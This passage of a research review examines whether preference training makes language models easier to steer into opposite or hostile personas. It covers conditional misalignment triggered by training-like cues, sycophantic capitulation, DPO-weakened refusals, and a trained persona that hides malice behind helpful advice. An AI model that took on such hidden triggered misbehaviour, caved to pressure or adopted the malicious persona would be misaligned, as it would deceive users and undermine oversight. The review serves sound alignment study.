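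Two other results fit the simpler account. The same formula also described a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news. The return of a suppressed persona may therefore be ordinary in-context learning, as Millière argued. Llama 3.1 70B also began to match the personas after a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. A large tuned model could therefore be easy to steer because it learns quickly from examples, regardless of what preference training did to it.

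### Suppression that stops at the edge of the training data

All these formulas give a behaviour a single prior weight, but training may lower that weight in some contexts and leave it high in others. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this pattern when they tried to prevent emergent misalignment.

In one experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were fine-tuned on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if and only if the dish contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions and scored as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. But on versions of three questions with a sea or fishing theme, it gave misaligned answers 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time. Those questions were not about recipes, so the model had learned something broader than poisoning fish dishes, but it showed this only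 when the theme of the question was related to fish.

A second experiment mixed the insecure code from the original work on emergent misalignment with ordinary helpful conversations. The researchers asked the test questions both without a system prompt and with one that resembled the coding tasks. With no system prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When the prompt resembled the coding tasks, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25% with 90%. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 31.2% and 43.3%. Some misalignment appeared even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

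For GPT-4o at the 20% share, the system prompt multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by at least 70, compared with 55 in the earlier worked case, even though the prompt contained nothing hostile. The prompt works by resembling the training data, so a test of how much hostile text it takes to change a model's behaviour would miss this kind of weakness.

The result also changes how to read earlier evidence that misalignment is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues suppressed misalignment with 200 harmless examples, but they tested for it with ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Even after all 10,000, models that looked aligned on the standard questions could still be misaligned when the prompt contained cues related to code.

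Models did not seem to become broadly misaligned when trained on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested for teaching. But GPT-4.1 trained on the same data was significantly misaligned when the test questions included cues from those requests. Models trained with inoculation prompting could also still show misalignment when given prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, even some with the opposite meaning.

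Here the researchers put the bad behaviour into the training data, and the cues that trigger it came from the same data. The simplest explanation is that the bad examples taught the model to misbehave in one context and the good examples taught it to behave well in another. The model behaves well until a particular cue appears, much like the hidden character Nardo described, but good training didn't have to create an opposite character for this to happen.

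In these experiments, adding good data did not, on average, make bad behaviour easier to bring out. With the coding prompt, misalignment rose steadily with the share of insecure code, so adding good conversations reduced it even in the context where it survived. On some individual questions, however, misalignment under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share, so models trained on proportionally more good data misbehaved more often than models trained on less. The researchers checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the difference between peak and trough was larger than chance would explain. This exception to the average pattern is small, and nobody has explained it.

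Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their results show that suppression can be patchy, but not that preference training causes this. For RLHF, they cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied a model that had gone through RLHF after becoming misaligned. RLHF also suppressed the misalignment in some contexts and left it in others.

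## Whether tuned models take on bad personas more readily than base models

The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to steer a base model and its tuned versions towards the same bad persona and compare how readily they adopt it. Experiments that do exactly this are rare. Researchers have more often measured how models answer without any steering, how they respond to social pressure, or how well one tuned model plays a role compared with another. The results are mixed.

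### Stated tendencies and the number of RLHF steps

Nardo and Wolf et al. both cite *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022). Its dataset contains hundreds of statements for each of more than a hundred traits and opinions, some typical of a person with the trait and others of a person without it. The model reads one statement and answers yes or no to whether it would say such a thing. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond et al., 2024) reuses the data and the format, and mixes both kinds of statement so that a model that tends to answer yes doesn't appear to have the trait.

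According to Wolf and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found that certain negative behaviours got worse with more RLHF steps. That is a fault in the training, but the questions used to test for these traits contain no steering text, so the answers show only how often the model exhibits the behaviours by default, not how easily it can be steered into them.

In the dataset's sycophancy questions, a user states a view and then asks the model to choose between answers, one of which agrees with that view. These questions are the part of the study closest to a steering test, because the user's view pushes the model toward one answer. Perez and colleagues report similar sycophancy for models with various numbers of RL steps, including none, so more RLHF did not make the models noticeably easier to steer on these questions.

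The pretrained models' agreement with the user is surprising, but Perez and colleagues suggest that it arises because internet text contains many conversations between people with similar views. A post on the Alignment Forum, *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, repeated one of the sycophancy tests on OpenAI's models and got a different result. The base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence, and larger base models were no more sycophantic. Two tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

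Readers of the post looked for a technical explanation. A small change to the end of the prompt moved the two base models only to 56.7% and 52.6%. Counting how often the model preferred the agreeable answer, instead of averaging its probability, gave similar results. One reader suspected that the model with zero RL steps had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez had told the post's author that it had not. All of these models are now obsolete, but newer work suggests one reason base models can differ so much.

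### Giving way to the user

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, from 30 lineages of open models, each a training path from a base model to a released one. Each test contains a short moral story and a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", that the researchers wrote as the assistant's answer. The user then disagrees, asks whether the assistant is sure, or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a verdict.

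Models sometimes reverse their verdicts even without pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B reversed its verdict after a neutral remark with an average probability of 46%. Huang and Cai therefore use the neutral remark as a control and count only the extra reversals that pressure causes, which they call capitulation.

OLMo-3 7B's score for capitulating to a contrary opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when instruction data was introduced late in pretraining. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at the first checkpoint measured. Apertus 8B rarely capitulated until supervised fine-tuning, which raised its score from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 of the lineages, the score changed by a median of 0.11 between the base model and the released one, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

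Differences in pretraining data are therefore a plausible reason why the older base models gave different results. These differences also complicate any comparison between base and tuned models. A recent base model may have been pretrained on a good deal of assistant-like text, so some of the effect of "becoming an assistant" may already be in the baseline.

The stories that make a model give way also change considerably, which the averages don't show. Huang and Cai tried to predict which stories would make each released model give way from earlier checkpoints, after accounting for how those checkpoints answered without pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, the checkpoint from its own preference stage removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a sibling model trained from the same base by a different route removed only 19%. For the six released models in this comparison, the base removed at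 most 15% on the moral stories. The base predicted much better, removing 33% to 94%, for five OLMo-3 models that skipped SFT and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

Preference training can therefore change a model's weak points considerably while leaving its average score almost the same. A search should find some questions on which tuning made the model easier to steer and others on which it made the model harder to steer, so isolated examples of a tuned model taking on a bad persona are weak evidence of tuning's overall effect.

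De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separate the two quantities that matter here, the starting point and the size of the push. They gave 56 models questions with one true and one false answer. A model's truth margin S is the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one, and social pressure changes it:

$$S_{\text{pressure}}=S_0+\Delta S$$

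The model flips to the false answer if S is positive before the pressure and negative afterwards. In 23 matched pairs of base and tuned models, tuning reduced the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3% on questions that both versions answered correctly without pressure.

The median truth margin grew by 10.75 after tuning, but the same pressure also moved the tuned models further, by a median of 2.67. Suppose a base model has a margin of 2 and loses 3 under pressure, while its tuned version has a margin of 12 and loses 6. The tuned model moves twice as far but still keeps the true answer. This is the case in the earlier toy table where the gain doubles but the threshold rises.

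Part of this is due to scale, since the tuned models' margins varied 3.9 times as widely across questions as the base models' did. Relative to each model's own spread, the difference in sensitivity was too small to distinguish from zero, but the increase in the margin was still large.

The same effect could mislead anyone who compares the slopes of steering curves. Suppose tuning only multiplies all of a model's log-odds by four. A hostile persona that started at log-odds of −2 and gained 0.5 per sentence now starts at −8 and gains 2 per sentence. Its default rate has fallen from 12% to 0.03%, but the threshold is still four sentences. Some of the fivefold rise in β that Wolf and colleagues estimated might come from this kind of sharpening, which doesn't make the bad persona any easier to reach.

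Tuning can make a model easier to push, though De Marez and colleagues found that it usually does the opposite above 7 billion parameters. When each model faced the kind of pressure that worked best on it, the tuned version was more robust than the base version in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. In models below 7 billion parameters, the flip rate typically rose by 42 percentage points where tuning hurt and fell by only 9 where it helped. Small models gained less margin from tuning, and those with up to 2 billion parameters also became more sensitive relative to their own spread.

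The effect of tuning also depended on the kind of pressure. Tuning cut flips by 9.1 percentage points when users stated their own beliefs, by 6.3 when the prompt appealed to other people's authority, and by only 0.7 when the user offered a bribe, so a test of bribery alone would have shown almost no effect.

Neither study tests the Waluigi effect directly. That claim is about a trait that developers train against, but preference training may reward sycophancy, since people tend to prefer answers that match their views. Changing an answer under pressure is also different from adopting a hostile character. Both studies still show that a tuned model isn't necessarily easier to sway than its base model.

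### Better at playing any part

A second simple explanation is that tuning makes models better at playing any character on request, good or bad. A comparison with unrelated personas would test this. If so, most of the change should appear after SFT, because SFT already teaches a model to follow instructions.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) claims that models learn to follow persona prompts during instruction tuning. This seems too strong, because base models can already write as characters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from text that base models had written in character, and the share of successful attempts generally rose as pretraining continued. Tuning probably makes models more likely to take on a character when asked directly, rather than giving them the ability to portray one.

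*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) provides the clearest comparison of SFT and preference training. Each persona combines a demographic group with an opinion. Some are congruous, meaning the opinion is more common in that group, and others are incongruous, such as a political liberal who wants higher military spending. Each model wrote 50 statements in the voice of each persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the persona's opinion or the opposing one.

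The models tested were two sizes of Tülu 2, an open model built on Llama 2, each in an SFT version and a DPO version. The table gives the percentage of statements that supported the persona's opinion. "Opinion only" marks personas with no stated demographic group.

| Political personas | SFT, 7B | DPO, 7B | SFT, 70B | DPO, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion only | 86.2 | 92.4 | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| Congruous | 90.0 | 93.5 | 86.3 | 90.6 |
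| Incongruous | 63.8 | 69.5 | 75.6 | 81.5 |

Scores for personas related to race and gender also rose. Across the categories and both sizes, the increase was between 3.5 and 11.7 percentage points. The overall average was 81.1% for SFT and 87.8% for DPO. Meta's Llama 2 chat models, trained with RLHF on different data, averaged 90.3%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to better instruction following, and the breadth of the improvement supports this explanation. However, SFT accounts for only part of the increase, since DPO added to it. The study included neither a base model nor hostile personas, so it can't show how much SFT contributed or whether hostile personas would have gained more than the others.

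One result from Liu and colleagues bears on whether models are easiest to turn into the opposite of what they are by default. They asked each model the original survey questions without a persona and compared its answers with its steerability. Models should have been easier to steer towards the opinions they didn't choose if rejected opinions were especially easy to call up, and towards the opinions they did choose if only the starting point mattered. The models were more steerable towards their default opinion 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance and supports neither prediction. However, opinions on public policy are not the traits that developers mainly train for or against.

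The RLHF models also gave less varied statements in character than the other models did, with semantic diversity falling by up to 58.2%. A tuned model may therefore take on a persona more reliably but portray it more stereotypically.

Miehling and colleagues measured how far statements describing a trait move a model's yes/no answers. Their steerability index is roughly the change in the model's score as a share of the range from "never shows the trait" to "always shows it". If a model shows a trait 30% of the time by default and 80% when steered, the index is 0.5. On average, a single statement moved Llama 3 8B by 0.22 towards a trait or 0.56 away from it.

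This does not by itself show that models slip readily into bad characters, because moving "away" only means that the model shows less of whatever trait the researchers named. Moving away from agreeableness makes a model ruder, but moving away from psychopathy is an improvement. The starting point also limits how far the index can move in each direction. A model that is agreeable 95% of the time can move only 0.05 further towards agreeableness but 0.95 away from it. Preference training that makes a model very polite therefore leaves room for a larger swing towards rudeness, even if each sentence of steering has no more effect than before.

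All six models in that study were tuned, so it doesn't compare tuned models with base models. More advanced models generally responded more strongly and needed fewer statements to reach their limit. Miehling and colleagues think this is likely connected to in-context learning, which would make steerability partly a by-product of general ability.

Other researchers say that tuned models are hard to steer. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) argues that these models are good at being helpful assistants but have trouble playing other roles. When a prompt asks them to play a six-year-old, a struggling student or a survey respondent, they drift back towards articulate, knowledgeable answers.

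This is compatible with the results for Tülu 2. Supporting higher military spending requires only a different opinion, whereas writing like a six-year-old means giving up vocabulary and knowledge the assistant normally uses. Many bad personas may be closer to the first case. A villain can be as fluent and well organised as an assistant, so a model might play a manipulator convincingly even if it plays a child badly. A test whose only neutral characters are children and pirates could therefore make villains look unusually easy to elicit.

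### Two models, two prompt formats

Prompt format also complicates comparisons between base and tuned models. Developers train chat models on text with special markers that show who is speaking, and a base model may never have learned what those markers mean. If each model gets its usual format, the comparison varies both the tuning and the prompt format.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compares OLMo-3 after pretraining, SFT, DPO and the final reinforcement learning on 1,652 requests for advice, but acknowledges that the differences reflect the input format as well as the training. The variety of personas in the advice declined over the course of tuning with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, but rose from 2.48 to 3.01 with Gemma-4-31B.

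Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to rewrite their persona instructions as descriptions of a fictional character before a base model could use them. This means the base model was prompted to write a story about somebody else, while the tuned model was told how to behave. If the tuned model acts more like a villain, it may be because only the tuned model was directly instructed to.

In their main measurements, Huang and Cai give both models plain text with "User" and "Assistant" labels. This makes the inputs identical, but it takes the tuned model out of the format in which its developers trained it to behave well. The work on conditional misalignment showed that behaviour can depend strongly on whether a prompt resembles the training data. A tuned model could therefore look easier to push into a bad persona in plain text than it is in a real chat. De Marez and colleagues compromised by asking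 every model the same question and adding an extra change of speaker for models that use a chat template.

No single format is fair to both base and tuned models, so the strongest evidence would be an effect that appears in several formats. Comparing an SFT model with its DPO version avoids most of this problem, because both normally use the same chat format.

### A preference stage that did backfire

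One comparison between SFT and DPO comes close to the pattern that worries Nardo. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found that preference training weakened OLMo 2 7B's refusals when a harmful request came with an unrelated, harmless addition. They sampled 100 answers to each of 120 such prompts. The SFT model almost never complied, with or without the addition. The DPO model rarely complied without the addition, but complied about 7% of the time with it.

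Preference training left the default rate of bad behaviour low but made the behaviour easier to bring out than before the training. The effect also appeared in the 32B version. A test that used only the bare requests would have missed this effect.

The researchers then traced the cause by computing, for each preference pair, the difference between the network's activations on the preferred and the rejected answer. They looked for pairs whose difference pointed in the same direction as the change in the model's behaviour. Among the best matches were mislabelled pairs, in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Nobody had planted these pairs, since several language models had written the candidate answers and GPT-4o had scored them with a rubric.

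Xiao and Aranguri tested whether the pairs were responsible by changing 30,000 of the 378,341 pairs and repeating the DPO training from the SFT model. Removing the suspect pairs lowered the rate of harmful answers to 2.9%, and swapping their labels lowered it to 1.7%. These results are much stronger evidence of a cause than any comparison of finished models.

The result also favours the mundane explanation that the model learned the bad behaviour from preference data that rewarded it in certain contexts. If training against harmful compliance had itself created an opposite character, correcting the labels should have made the problem worse, or at least not reduced it so much. The remaining 1.7% could come from bad pairs that the method missed, though the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. The behaviour was also compliance with harmful requests, which doesn't require a model to take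 on a hostile persona.

### How firmly a trained character holds

The opposing view is that good post-training makes the default persona harder to dislodge. De Marez and colleagues' results for large models are some of the best evidence for this. Work on deliberately trained characters provides another kind of evidence.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) trained 11 personas into instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas included a loving one, a humorous one and one that hides malice behind helpful advice. For each persona, a larger model wrote answers in character, and DPO trained the smaller model to prefer these to its own ordinary answers. The trained model then wrote descriptions of itself and held conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers trained it further on this text with SFT.

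One test compared trained characters with personas created by a system prompt or a steering vector. The models were told to stop any role-play and answer naturally, and a separate classifier then tried to identify the intended persona from each answer. Models with a prompted persona often reverted to the generic helpful assistant, while the trained characters kept their personas best on average.

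This shows that training changed what the model treats as its natural behaviour. It is weaker evidence about whether the model resists a new persona, because a model trained to be sarcastic obeys an instruction to be itself by staying sarcastic. Prompting the sarcastic model to be kind would have been closer to a steering attack.

In another experiment, which comes closer to testing this, the original model answered a question in its usual assistant style, and a fine-tuned model then continued the conversation. The earlier answer was evidence for the ordinary assistant persona, so a model that only followed the context would have kept that style. The scores below measure how well the classifier could identify the trained persona in the continuation, where 1 is perfect.

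| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own text | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

A trained character can persist through at least one turn of contrary evidence. Preference training produced some of this stability, and the extra SFT added considerably more. The same training might help developers protect a good default persona, but it also works for the malicious character.

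Maiya and colleagues also measured how persona training affected opposing traits. They told each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, then had a judge model identify the choice. They used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits. Training for a loving persona, or one devoted to human flourishing, made the model less likely to choose traits such as arrogance. Training for the malicious persona had the reverse effect. The written descriptions used in training mentioned only desired behaviour, so the models suppressed the opposite traits without being told to.

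This result is some evidence against Nardo's claim that strengthening a character also strengthens its opposite. The prompt offered the opposing trait, and the trained models adopted it less often. But the models were free to refuse, and a hidden opposite character might appear only under stronger prompting. A more direct test would measure how much text it takes to make the loving model arrogant, before and after its training.

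Lu and colleagues found that persona prompts can still push tuned models a long way along the Assistant Axis. The details of the training seem to matter a great deal. In OLMo-3 7B, Huang and Cai found that the ordinary assistant branch yielded to pressure less than the base model, while the reasoning branch yielded more, with changes of about 0.15 or less in each case. Clark's steering scores for the two branches are noisy but fit this pattern.

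Clark suggests that safety data in the assistant branch taught the model to detect and block attempts to override its persona. The scores are so noisy that this is only a hypothesis. But both branches had preference training, so its presence alone can't explain why one became easier to steer and the other harder.

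## Experiments that would tell the accounts apart

Comparing released models can't settle the dispute because they differ in too many ways. Developers change the data, the training method and often the prompt format from one checkpoint to the next, and a single set of preference data rewards many traits at once. A controlled experiment can change one thing at a time, and the accounts disagree enough to make such an experiment worthwhile.

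### What each account predicts

The table gives the expected change after preference training for a trait. "None" means that the account makes no prediction.

| Account | Default rate of the opposite | Threshold against the base model | Gain per sentence | Opposite against an unrelated persona | Does SFT alone produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waluigi effect | Falls | Falls | Rises | Opposite becomes easier | Probably, but less than RLHF |
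| Mixture model | Falls | Either way | Rises | Gain rises for both | Yes, if SFT narrows the default style |
| Alignment paradox | Falls | Falls | Rises | Opposite becomes easier | None |
| Compensation theorem | Barely changes | None | None | Only the opposite strengthens | Yes, if the model barely changes |
| Displacement | Can rise | Falls if the default rate rises | None | Depends on the paired answers | No |
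| Suppression | Falls | Rises | Unchanged | Opposite becomes harder | Yes |
| Better role-play | None | Falls | Rises | Same for both | Yes, mostly |

Under the Waluigi effect, the gain has to rise because the persona starts from lower log-odds and still reaches 50% with less text. West and Aydin's paradox leads to nearly the same entries, so experiments that use only prompts can't distinguish the two accounts. But only the paradox requires the network's activations for the two traits to become better separated.

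The mixture model allows the threshold to move either way, but it makes a more specific prediction about unrelated personas. Suppose a casual persona and an unrelated one both start with a prior weight of 5% and a gain of 0.5 per sentence. Each then takes 5.9 sentences to reach 50%. Training for formality narrows the default style, which doubles both gains, but it also divides the casual persona's odds by 55, as in the earlier worked case. The unrelated persona now takes 2.9 sentences and the casual one takes 7. If β rises for the reason the mixture model suggests, training against casualness should make the unrelated persona easier to reach than the casual one.

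Two cells are empty for the compensation theorem because it doesn't specify how a prompt changes the weights. Under displacement, which behaviour becomes more likely depends on what the two answers in a pair have in common. SFT can't cause this kind of displacement because it has no rejected answers to make less likely.

### A study with five arms

Formality is a good trait for a first study because it has a clear opposite, it shows in almost any sentence, and a model that becomes too chatty harms nobody. All five arms start from the same base model.

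| Arm | Training | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | The starting point |
| SFT | Ordinary assistant answers, half formal and half casual | The effect of learning to follow instructions |
| Formal | The same SFT, then preference training for formal answers | The effect on the casual persona |
| Casual | The same SFT, then preference training for casual answers | The effect on the formal persona |
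| Short | The same SFT, then preference training for shorter answers | The effect of preference training as such |

The formal and casual arms train the model toward opposite styles. Web text may make one style easier to elicit than the other, but averaging over both arms removes most of that advantage. Formal answers tend to be longer, so the answers in each formality pair should be about the same length, and those in each length pair should be equally formal.

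The SFT arm shows the effect of general assistant training, but not whether SFT for formality would have the same effect as preference training for formality. To find out, the researchers could continue supervised fine-tuning of the SFT model on only the preferred answers from the formal arm.

To steer a model, the researchers place 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences in the target style before a neutral question. Miehling and colleagues similarly use a "steering budget" that sets the number of statements in the prompt, and they test steering toward more and less of each trait separately. All arms should get the same human-written sentences, because if each model wrote its own, a sentence from one arm could carry more evidence than a sentence from another. Each length needs many different texts. Arora and colleagues used 50 prompts for each combination of model and dataset, and they discarded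 the last tenth of the context window because many models deteriorate there.

The model then answers in its own words, and a judge decides which persona the answer expresses without knowing which arm it came from. A commenter on Nardo's post asked for blind tests like this, with predictions written down beforehand.

Prompt format is much less of a problem here than in comparisons of released models, because the researchers do the training themselves and can use the same plain "User" and "Assistant" labels in SFT, preference training and every test. The base model then gets the same text as the tuned models, and the tuned models stay in the format they learned. Repeating the experiment with a second format would show whether the result depends on that choice.

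The formula from Bigelow and colleagues, b + γN^c, can summarise each curve. Because each sentence may add less than the one before, the researchers have to compare slopes at the same number of sentences. If a curve never reaches 50%, they should record its threshold as "more than 32" and keep it in the analysis, because dropping such thresholds would remove the models that were hardest to steer.

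The threshold should be the main outcome, since the gain can rise just because tuning rescales all the log-odds.

### Why the unrelated persona matters most

Suppose it takes 6 steering sentences to reach the casual persona in the SFT model and 4 in the formal arm. The difference could be a Waluigi effect, or preference training may have made the model quicker to adopt any persona. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers also need to test personas unrelated to formality, such as an incurable optimist or somebody who relates everything to gardening. Half of the steering sentences for these personas should be formal and half casual.

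The unrelated personas must also start out as hard to reach as the casual ones. Suppose the only effect of training is to raise every gain by half. A casual persona that took 6 sentences to reach would then take 4, and an unrelated one that took 3 would take 2. The casual persona would drop by two sentences and the unrelated one by only one, even though training had no special effect on the casual persona. If both started at 6, both would fall to 4 and this false difference would disappear.

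Ideally, the personas should have the same default rate as well as the same threshold. A persona that starts at log-odds of −6 and gains 1 per sentence has a threshold of six sentences, and so does one that starts at −3 and gains 0.5. But if training adds 1 to the log-odds of both, the first threshold falls to five sentences and the second to four.

If the researchers match personas by testing fifty and keeping those with a measured threshold near 6, some will qualify by chance, and their thresholds will change when measured again, even without training. Measuring the selected personas again before training, with a new set of prompts, gives an unbiased baseline. Using about ten unrelated personas also limits the effect of any one that responds oddly.

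The comparison is then a difference in differences, which subtracts the change in the unrelated personas from the change in the opposite one.

| Persona | SFT model | After preference training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite (casual) | 6 sentences | 4 sentences | −2 |
| Unrelated | 6 sentences | 4.5 sentences | −1.5 |
| Difference in differences | | | −0.5 |

Only half a sentence of the fall is specific to the opposite persona. A study that didn't test unrelated personas would have reported an effect of two sentences, four times as large.

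The short-answer arm makes it possible to subtract the effect of training for brevity as well. Suppose that in this arm the casual persona falls from 6 sentences to 5 and the unrelated ones fall from 6 to 5.25. The specific change from training for brevity is then −0.25, perhaps because short answers sound casual. Subtracting that leaves −0.25 for training on formality.

Detecting an effect this small requires many training runs. If the difference in differences averages −0.5 and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, five runs give a 95% confidence interval from about −1.1 to +0.1, which includes zero. Twelve runs narrow it to about −0.8 to −0.2. Each run needs its own random seed from SFT onwards, because a thousand prompts to one trained model test only one training run.

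Clark's work on internal steering shows that results from a single seed can be misleading. Steering against a learned behaviour often degraded a model's text sooner than steering with it, but over 500 runs, only 8% of the questions showed this asymmetry in a consistent direction across seeds. The seeds changed the steering adapters, not the language models, but an apparent difference between a trait and its opposite could arise by chance in the same way.

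### Varying the KL coefficient and the pairs

Under the compensation theorem, the opposed persona must gain most when the trained trait becomes stronger but the model as a whole hardly changes. To test this, the researchers would train the formal and casual arms with several values of the KL coefficient λ and several training lengths, then look for runs that are equally formal but at different distances from the SFT model. They need to match the runs on formality because a heavy KL penalty also keeps the trained trait weak. They also need to measure the KL divergence on the test prompts, since λ alone doesn't determine it. If compensation occurs, the casual persona should be easiest to reach in the runs that became formal with the least overall change.

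To test displacement, the researchers vary how much the two answers in each pair differ. In the ordinary version, every pair sets a formal answer against a casual one. In the similar version, both answers are formal and one is only slightly more so, so they are nearly alike, as "No" and "Never" are in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. If displacement occurs, the preferred answers should lose probability in the similar version, and the casual default rate may rise. Repeating the similar version with freshly sampled answers should remove most of the effect.

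### A study that ran part of the design

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran something close to the formal and casual arms. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers, at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. They trained a separate copy of a model towards each end of each dimension, then measured which end each copy chose by default and whether it could follow an instruction to answer from either end. They used SFT on three models, RLHF on Llama 3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini.

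Fine-tuning made the opposite view harder to elicit. Before SFT, Llama 3.1 followed the instructions for both ends on 88% of the held-out questions. Afterwards, it chose the trained end almost every time by default and followed both instructions on only 0.9% of questions. With DPO, the size of the drop depended on the KL penalty. The model still followed both instructions on more than 80% of questions when λ was 2, but on fewer than 25% when λ was 0.05.

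The effect was much weaker in free text. A judge model scored the free-text answers of Llama models instructed to take the opposite view, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance. The average fell from 6.28 before SFT to 5.12 after it. The trained models could therefore still argue for a view they almost never chose in the multiple-choice test, which is a good reason for the five-arm study to score free text.

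Dierking and colleagues also asked the models which answer matched a given view, without asking them to adopt it. The share of questions on which Llama 3.1 could identify the matching answers for both ends fell from 76% to 11%. Further SFT on such recognition questions raised this share to 94%, and the share on which the model could follow both steering instructions to 95%. The model still kept its trained default on 90% of questions. This fits the suppression account, because the models quickly recovered what they seemed to have lost. But the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so the extra training may have improved steering directly.

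The RLHF runs are relevant to the compensation theorem but don't properly test it. After training, the free-text score for following instructions, averaged over both ends, was 4.31 at λ = 0.1 and 5.38 at λ = 0.001, so the heavier penalty went with a less steerable model. Someone expecting compensation would not predict this. However, the penalty covered only the balance between the two answers on offer. At λ = 0.1, the models had moved most of their probability to other text, so they had not stayed close to the starting model in the sense the theorem requires.

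The study falls short of the full design. It ran each configuration only once and steered with an instruction instead of increasing amounts of text. GPT-4.1 mini had already been tuned before the experiment. The study also had no arm trained on an irrelevant property and tested no unrelated persona, so we can't tell whether the models lost the opposite view in particular or became worse at following multiple-choice instructions in general.

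### Open checkpoints

Researchers can also run the steering tests on existing models without training anything. Several open families include checkpoints from successive stages.

| Family | Sizes | Published stages |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Base, SFT, DPO, RL |
| OLMo 3 | 7B | Base, then SFT, DPO and RL in separate assistant and reasoning branches; also RL straight from the base |
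| OLMo 3.1 Instruct | 32B | Base, SFT, DPO, final model |
| Tülu 3 | 8B | Llama 3.1 base, SFT, DPO, final model |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B | Base, SFT, RL, DPO, final alignment stage |
| InternLM2 | 7B | Base, SFT, RLHF on newly sampled answers |

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on adapting answers to the user's own variety of language, lists the training stages for OLMo and Tülu. *Represented but misread* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning before DPO. Because OLMo's stages come in a different order, a change that appears at the DPO stage in both models is less likely to result from how late that stage comes. A broader survey could follow the design of *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models that compares base, SFT and aligned checkpoints from seven families, 21 models in all.

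OLMo is also the best starting point for the five-arm study. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) released the training data, the code and thousands of intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* does the same for the newer family. Huang and Cai's results on sycophancy showed that the OLMo 3 base model had already seen instruction data late in pretraining, so an earlier checkpoint would be a cleaner "base" arm.

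Existing comparisons of released models disagree. Dierking and colleagues cite work by Sorensen and colleagues in which tuned models were less steerable than their base models across many tasks. Liu and colleagues found that steerability increased after preference training, but they warn that differences in the training data could be responsible. A survey of checkpoints could show whether there is a consistent pattern, but finding the cause would take the controlled study.

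### What would refute each account

The Waluigi effect doesn't hold for formality if, in both mirrored arms, the opposite persona's threshold falls no further than the unrelated personas' thresholds. The confidence interval for this difference has to be narrow, because a wide interval around zero would still be compatible with an effect. Better role-play can't be the explanation either if the unrelated personas' thresholds don't drop from the base model to the SFT model.

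The suppression account holds that preference training makes the opposite persona rarer without removing the model's ability to produce it. Either of two results would refute this. The first is that the opposite persona takes less text to reach after preference training than in the base model, and that the drop is larger than for unrelated personas. The second is that 32 casual sentences have no effect on a model that they easily changed before training, which would mean the training had removed the ability.

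The mixture model's explanation for a rising β is wrong if preference training makes the default style narrower and the gain stays the same for every persona. Its guarantee about long prompts is also doubtful if a persona's curve levels off well below 50%.

To test the paradox, the researchers would have to extract a new steering vector from each arm and measure how large a push, relative to the typical size of the activations, turns half of the formal answers casual. If formal and casual activations become better separated but the required push grows, the paradox's claim that better separation makes the model easier to steer is wrong.

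If similar pairs raise the casual default rate no more than distinct ones do, displacement isn't the cause.

No experiment on behaviour could refute the compensation theorem, because the components in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* need not be recognisable personas. Experiments can refute only the practical claim that gentle training of a good persona strengthens its recognisable opposite. That claim fails if, among training runs that make the model equally formal, there is no link between how little the model changes overall and how easy a casual persona is to elicit.

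### What formality cannot show

Training a model to be formal would not test the pretence that matters most in Nardo's argument about RLHF, because a casual writer has no reason to pose as a formal one. If the study found no specific effect, that would count against the general claim that training any trait makes its opposite easier to elicit, but not against the argument about hidden characters.

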